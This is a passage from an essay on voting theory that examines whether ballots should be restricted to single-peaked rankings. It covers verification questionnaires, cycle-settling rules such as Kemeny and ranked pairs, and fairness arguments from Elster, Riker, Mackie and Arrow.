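### Checking the ranking and recording the truth

Conitzer's check on the quick questionnaire lets the organiser save questions without forcing anyone to misreport. The organiser asks the voter to confirm each neighbouring pair in the recorded ranking, which takes m − 1 comparisons for m alternatives. If the voter confirms every pair, the ranking must be correct, because the neighbouring pairs determine the whole order. Otherwise the organiser switches to ordinary sorting and records whatever ranking the voter has.

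If a share α of the voters don't fit the axis, the average number of questions per voter is of order m + αm log m. With few alternatives, the exact numbers matter more than this formula. If the organiser uses the method that starts from the ends of the axis, the questionnaire and the check together take at most 2(m − 1) questions. For ten alternatives, that is 18 questions, while sorting takes at least 22 in the worst case. If a failed check means starting over, the procedure saves questions on average only if fewer than about 18 per cent of voters fail it. This limit rises to about 39 per cent with twenty alternatives and about 62 per cent with a hundred.

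An organiser who doesn't know the axis can use another voter's ranking as a guide, but the check can then fail if either voter's ranking doesn't fit the axis. If each voter has a 10 per cent chance of not fitting, independently of the others, the check fails up to 19 per cent of the time. Conitzer warns against using the same guide throughout, since a guide who doesn't fit could make the check fail for almost everybody. The organiser can instead use the previous voter as the guide for each new one, or change guides when too many checks fail.

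With this procedure, the organiser also learns how many voters have preferences that don't fit the axis, which the ballot requirement would hide. But cycles can return, and voters may be able to create them by lying, so the organiser needs a rule for settling cycles.

### Settling cycles after the vote

Such a rule lets the organiser accept every ranking. The Kemeny rule, ranked pairs and maximal lotteries all elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. If voters are honest, all three would elect a in the example of the unpopular centrist, where the single-peaked requirement can make b win.

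To apply the Kemeny rule to the three-voter cycle, the organiser counts each ranking's agreements with the ballots. The ranking "a, b, c" agrees with two voters about a and b, two about b and c, and one about a and c, for a score of five out of nine. The rankings "b, c, a" and "c, a, b" also score five, and the other three score four each. The rule therefore leaves a three-way tie, which the organiser can break by lot.

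The ballot requirement produced these same three rankings, one on each possible axis, so in this cycle its result is as good as Kemeny's. But under the requirement the organiser's axis decides which alternative wins, while drawing lots gives each an equal chance. The harm from the requirement comes in groups without a cycle, where the Kemeny rule follows the majorities.

Cycles in large elections are rarely so symmetrical, so the sizes of the majorities can usually settle them. Ranked pairs goes through the majorities from largest to smallest and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle. In the Oakland school board election, it keeps Resnick's 557-vote win over Manigo, then Hutchinson's 299-vote win over Resnick, and discards Manigo's 46-vote win over Hutchinson. Hutchinson wins, followed by Resnick and then Manigo, and the Kemeny rule gives the same order. Both rules reverse the smallest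 majority, which seems easier to defend than letting an organiser's choice of axis decide which one to reverse.

A maximal lottery picks the winner at random, with chances set so that no candidate would beat the lottery on average in majority contests. In a cycle of three, each candidate's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two. In Oakland, Hutchinson would have had about a 62 per cent chance, Manigo 33 and Resnick 5. In the three-voter cycle, each alternative would have a one-in-three chance. The lottery treats the alternatives evenly, but voters may find it hard to accept that a candidate with a 5 per cent chance can take office.

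All three rules have drawbacks. The Kemeny rule is NP-hard to compute even with four voters, as Faliszewski and colleagues note, although a computer can easily handle a handful of alternatives. None is strategy-proof. A voter who knows how the organiser will settle a cycle may gain by creating a false one, as voter 3 did under the Borda count. But only about one public election in 120 lacks a Condorcet winner, so these rules seldom overrule a majority, whereas a ballot restriction applies to every voter in every election. Unless the group has good reason to expect false cycles, open ballots with a cycle-settling rule seem better for electing candidates.

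### Choosing the alternatives

The organiser can also choose the alternatives so that most people's preferences over them are likely to be single-peaked. For example, the organiser could ask a town first how much to spend and then what to spend it on, instead of asking it to choose among a library, a swimming pool and a tax cut. If this works, nobody has to misreport, and the group still gets a clear majority order.

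Splitting a question into parts with numerical answers may not prevent cycles, because a numerical scale doesn't guarantee single-peaked preferences. When MPs voted on what percentage of the House of Lords should be elected, some voted as if they preferred both 60 and 100 per cent to 80. Splitting a question also makes voters answer the first part without knowing the result of the second. For example, a resident who wants a large budget for a library but a small one for a pool might have to vote on the budget before knowing which will be built.

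Choosing the alternatives also gives the organiser power over the result. Suppose the five housemates, with peaks at 17, 18, 20, 21 and 23 degrees, each prefer whichever setting is closer to their peak. If every whole degree is on the list, 20 wins. An organiser who wants a warmer house could offer only 16, 17 and 22. The three housemates with the highest peaks then prefer 22, so it wins. Everyone has single-peaked preferences and votes honestly, and no cycle occurs, but the result is two degrees higher than with the full list.

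In the three-voter cycle, removing any one alternative produces a winner, but the organiser can make any alternative win by choosing which one to remove. Without a, b beats c; without b, c beats a; and without c, a beats b. Choosing the axis gives the organiser the same amount of power.

If there is a Condorcet winner, however, an organiser who chooses the alternatives has less power. The Condorcet winner beats every other alternative left on the list, so the organiser can defeat it only by removing it. Voters are likely to notice that a popular option is missing, but they may find it harder to see that the choice of axis has defeated an option still on the ballot. A group can limit the organiser's power further by letting any member add an alternative or, for quantities, by listing values at regular intervals.

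### Discussion before the vote

Discussion could prevent cycles even if voters still disagree about what to do, because it may lead them to see the issue in the same terms. If two opponents both start to think of a decision as a choice about how much to spend, their preferences can fit the same axis with different peaks.

In the Deliberative Polls that List, Luskin and colleagues studied, participants received balanced information and talked in moderated groups. The share whose rankings fitted a single axis increased more on less prominent issues, and among those who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Participants did not generally agree more about the best option afterwards, so growing consensus doesn't explain the result. This is good evidence about well-run events on unfamiliar issues, but weaker evidence about heated campaigns, where most voters already have firm opinions. Puppe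 describes the evidence on single-peakedness as mixed and cites doubts about issues on which compromise is difficult.

Rafiee Rad and Roy simulated discussions in which participants hear one another's rankings and adjust their own, with the size of the adjustment depending on how attached they are to their opinions. Discussion tended to bring the group closer to single-plateaued preferences, which are like single-peaked preferences but allow several tied favourites. But when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, it tended to make the group's preferences incoherent.

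Discussion can remove a cycle in voters' true preferences, whereas the ballot requirement changes only the ballots. Suppose voter 1 in the three-voter cycle speaks first, in favour of "a, b, c", and each of the others moves closer to that ranking by swapping one neighbouring pair. Voter 2 changes from "b, c, a" to "b, a, c", and voter 3 from "c, a, b" to "a, c, b". Nobody now ranks a last, so their preferences are single-peaked with a in the middle, and the cycle is gone. But the majority order is now voter 1's own ranking. If voter 2 had spoken first, b would have won, and if voter 3 had, c would have.

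Discussion can also create a cycle. Suppose three voters rank "a, b, c", "b, c, a" and "a, c, b", so that a is the Condorcet winner. After the second voter speaks, the first is too attached to their opinion to change it, but the third is partly persuaded and moves c above a, giving "c, a, b". The three rankings now form Condorcet's cycle. An organiser who relies on discussion therefore still needs a rule for settling cycles, and would do well to draw lots for the order of speakers.

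## Whether it is fair to limit the rankings voters may report

A clear result may justify a few false comparisons on the ballots. Suppose a committee has to set next year's budget by Friday, and nine of its eleven members have single-peaked preferences. Asking the other two to reverse a pair of options seems a small demand if it rules out a cycle.

Elster (1986) makes the main objection in *The Market and the Forum*. A voting rule can work only with the preferences people express, which may differ from the ones they have. Everyone may therefore prefer another option to the winner even when the ballots show no such option. Elster was thinking of voters who lie to get a better result, but the objection applies equally to forced misreports. The town that built a four-metre flood wall when every resident would have preferred no wall is an extreme case.

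Open ballots don't guarantee sincerity either, as a defender of the restriction can point out. But a committee that accepts every ranking will also have its budget by Friday if it agrees beforehand how to settle a cycle. So the defender must also assume that a result reached by settling a cycle is worse than one reached from ballots that produce no cycle. That depends on how much cycles matter, which political scientists have debated for decades.

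### Riker and Mackie on cycles

The American political scientist William Riker thought cycles were the normal condition of politics. *Can Populism Be Defended?* (Dowding, 2006) reports that Riker concluded in 1982 that election results are arbitrary, though not random. Different voting methods can pick different winners from the same rankings, so he thought no winner reflects the true structure of what people want. He added that politicians can control the agenda and voters can misreport, so nobody can infer voters' sincere preferences from a result. He thought elections don't reveal the will of the people but are still useful for removing bad rulers.

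Riker argued that cycles are common but rarely noticed because many elections record only first preferences, which hides any cycle (as summarised in Saunders 2005, *Why so much Stability?*). That explanation is weaker now that researchers have checked ranked ballots from many elections and found few cycles.

Mackie (2003), in *Democracy Defended*, re-examined the historical cycles that Riker and others reported, including one that Riker connected with the American Civil War. The book concludes that cycles and manipulation are not a serious worry, given how often they occur, how much harm they do and how easily they can be remedied. Mackie (2006), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory By Democratic Theory*, calls cycles "absent or trivial" among mass voters. Older estimates made them look common by assuming that all rankings are equally likely, which is the assumption that produces the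 most cycles. Mackie also rejects Riker's inference about sincerity, because the fact that any single result might hide some manipulation doesn't mean that all of them might.

Reviewers disagreed about Mackie's *Democracy Defended*. Don Herzog found its reply to Riker's best-known example devastating, while Hinich (2005), in a review with the same title, called the book's interpretation "excessively argumentative". Dowding found it strong on the historical evidence but less convincing on the theory.

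The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 1983 that majority cycles can be desirable because the losers on an issue can hope to win on it later, which gives them a reason to accept defeat. Mackie replies that outcomes most people oppose would cause more discontent than this hope would relieve.

Neither Mackie's view nor Riker's gives the ballot requirement much support. Mackie holds that cycles are rare, which would leave few to prevent. Riker considered a result arbitrary whenever the voting method hides an existing cycle, so keeping cycles off the ballots doesn't meet his objection. The requirement would also add to his worry about sincerity, because whenever the true preferences of an odd number of voters form a cycle, at least one accepted ballot must be false, and the organiser can't tell which.

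The requirement also does not fit Riker's more modest defence of elections, under which elections discipline politicians if bad politicians are more likely to lose office than good ones. Suppose the incumbent is a corrupt centrist whom voters on the left and right would both rank last. The requirement forbids them from reporting that ranking, so the incumbent might stay in office.

### Keeping charisma out of the count

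Another defence, which Conitzer mentions but does not analyse, is that requiring single-peaked ballots might make voters ignore candidates' charisma, which some people would consider an improvement. This defence holds only if charisma should not influence who governs and rejecting rankings that don't fit the left-right order is a good way to reduce its influence.

Elster gives some support to the idea that not every preference should count. Someone who buys a car for a silly reason mostly bears the consequences alone, but a voter helps choose a government for everybody. Other people may therefore object to results that depend on defective preferences. Elster's examples include spite, and desires that people have only because others have them or because they have given up on something better. Preferring a candidate for their smile might also count as defective.

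People seeking power might misuse any official system for screening out bad preferences. Elster cites a reply by the political theorist Robert Goodin, who argued that such screening, which he called "laundering preferences", is acceptable as self-censorship. Members of a hiring panel, for example, might agree to disregard how much they would enjoy a candidate's company. Requiring single-peaked ballots would be similar if the voters had agreed to both the requirement and the axis. Otherwise the organiser is censoring them, and can influence who wins by choosing the axis.

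Even voters who agree that charm shouldn't count would find the requirement a poor way to exclude it. In an election with a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing candidate, the organiser rejects only rankings that put the centrist last. A left-wing voter charmed by the right-wing candidate can still submit "right, centre, left", which is single-peaked. So if voters agree about who is charming, and some vote on charm alone, the requirement affects those voters only when the centrist is the least charming candidate, and even then they can put the most charming one first.

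The requirement also excludes some rankings based only on policy. Suppose a voter is left-wing on economics and conservative on social questions. This voter agrees with the left-wing candidate on economics and the right-wing candidate on social questions, but disagrees on both with the centrist, who is moderate on economics and liberal on social questions. The voter has good reason to rank the centrist last, and the ballot looks the same as that of someone who finds the centrist dull.

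Many respondents in Anthony Fowler's survey had views that didn't fit a single left-right dimension, and candidates' charm can't explain that, because the questions were about policies. Requiring single-peaked rankings is a crude way to filter out charm, though it might still help if charm were the usual reason for other rankings. A group that wants to ignore charm would do better to hide the candidates' identities, as orchestras do when they audition players behind a screen, because everyone could then report their rankings honestly.

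Voters who have to rank candidates by policy might eventually come to care more about policy. Elster discusses a similar hope about public debate, where people who start by paying lip service to the common good may end up believing in it. But a voter who swaps two names on a secret ballot doesn't give reasons or listen to replies, as people in a debate have to.

### Arrow's case for accepting every ranking

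In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow doubted that anyone could sort preferences neutrally, because deciding which ones are relevant "is itself a value judgment". He compared a man's dislike of factory smoke ruining his grounds with the same man's distaste for the existence of heathenism in Central Africa. Most people would count only the dislike of smoke, but some would count only the distaste for heathenism, and we can't tell who is right from the form of the two preferences. The same difficulty arises in deciding whether to allow a ranking that puts the centrist last.

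Arrow allowed a designer to leave out rankings only on the ground that nobody will hold them. A designer who knows nothing about people's preferences in advance therefore has to accept every ranking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

One objection is that organisers usually know something about voters' preferences. If the organiser of a vote on a thermostat setting knows that every voter's preferences are single-peaked, any ballot that is not single-peaked must be false, and rejecting it wrongs nobody. Arrow's reasoning is therefore compatible with the requirement in some votes on quantities, but it does not excuse the requirement in an election between candidates, where some voters probably hold the excluded rankings.

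Arrow also proposed a condition he called citizens' sovereignty, which forbids a procedure from fixing the order of any two alternatives in advance. Requiring single-peaked preferences meets this condition: on the axis a, b, c, the group can rank any two alternatives either way. But Arrow wanted all choices "to be possible if unanimously desired by the group", and under the requirement the group can't rank b below both a and c, even if every member wants to.

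### Who bears the burden

Mackie cites the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's description of a democratic voting rule as one that gives each person's view the greatest weight compatible with equal weight for everyone else's. Requiring single-peaked rankings can look even-handed because everyone gets the same ballot and every ballot has equal weight, but voters whose rankings aren't single-peaked can't put their view on a ballot.

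The same people may have this problem repeatedly. In a region with a linguistic minority, for example, the left-wing and right-wing parties might support schools in the minority's language while the centrist party wants to close them. Many speakers of that language would rank the centrist party last, whatever they think about taxes. At every election, they would have to report that they prefer it to one of the parties that would keep their schools open.

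Under the single-peaked requirement, whether voters can report honestly depends on their opinions, and those with unusual opinions are the most likely to lose out. Every voting method suits some people better than others, but a voter whose favourite politician isn't standing can still honestly rank the candidates who are. Where cycles are rare, the majority would give up little by letting people with unusual opinions report honestly.

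### Silence and false statements

People who lose a vote are more likely to accept the result if they had a fair chance to state their view. When a ballot excludes their view, the result has less authority over them. If the organiser forbids the ranking that each member actually holds, nobody has had that chance, and it is hard to see why anyone should regard the result as the group's decision.

Most elections use ballots that leave out much of what voters think. In plurality voting, a voter names one candidate, and in approval voting, a voter marks the acceptable candidates without ranking them. Few people believe that leaving out this information alone deprives the winner of authority.

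But these ballots let voters leave some preferences unstated, while the requirement would make some voters report false ones. A voter who ranks "a, c, b" can truthfully name a on a plurality ballot, or approve a alone or both a and c on an approval ballot. Neither ballot implies that the voter prefers b to c. The article *Self censorship for democrats* notes that free speech includes the option not to speak. Under the requirement, this voter can stay silent about b and c only by not voting.

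A ballot that records only first choices can lead to a bad result. In an example from Mackie, 40 voters rank "a, b, c", 35 rank "c, b, a" and 25 rank "b, c, a". Plurality voting elects a, although 60 voters rank it last. All these rankings are single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, so a single-peakedness requirement would let everyone report honestly. In pairwise votes, b would then beat a by 60 to 40 and c by 65 to 35.

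Forced misreports don't always produce worse winners, so the case against them is that they give the group false information about itself. After a plurality vote, the organiser can truthfully announce that a received the most first choices, but after a vote with restricted ballots, the organiser may announce that most voters prefer b to c when they don't. Recounting the ballots wouldn't reveal the mistake.

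A forced misreport need not be a lie if everyone knows about the restriction. Mackie makes this point about strategic votes. In 1957, some Democrats in Congress who supported desegregation said openly that they were voting against a desegregation amendment to save a school-aid bill, so they deceived nobody. Voters under a known restriction are not being dishonest either, but the count still uses rankings that differ from their real preferences.

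The organiser could instead let voters leave out any comparison they would have to falsify. That would be fairer, but majorities could then cycle again. Suppose three voters rank "a, b, c", two rank "b, c, a" and two rank "c, a, b". Only the last ranking is not single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, so the organiser lets those two voters put c first and leave the order of a and b blank. Among the voters who compare each pair, a then beats b by 3 to 2, b beats c by 5 to 2, and c beats a by 4 to 3.

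| Contest | If the two voters leave a and b blank | If they must submit "c, b, a" |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | a wins 3–2 | b wins 4–3 |
| b against c | b wins 5–2 | b wins 5–2 |
| c against a | c wins 4–3 | c wins 4–3 |

With the blanks, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The cycle disappears only when the two voters falsely claim to prefer b to a.

A ballot that asks only for each voter's peak avoids both problems, but the organiser has to be careful not to announce that a majority prefers the winner to every other option, because that may be false. The organiser can say that no more than half of the voters have their favourite to the left of the median, and no more than half to the right. In the example of the unpopular centrist, most voters named their favourites honestly and still got the candidate they ranked last.
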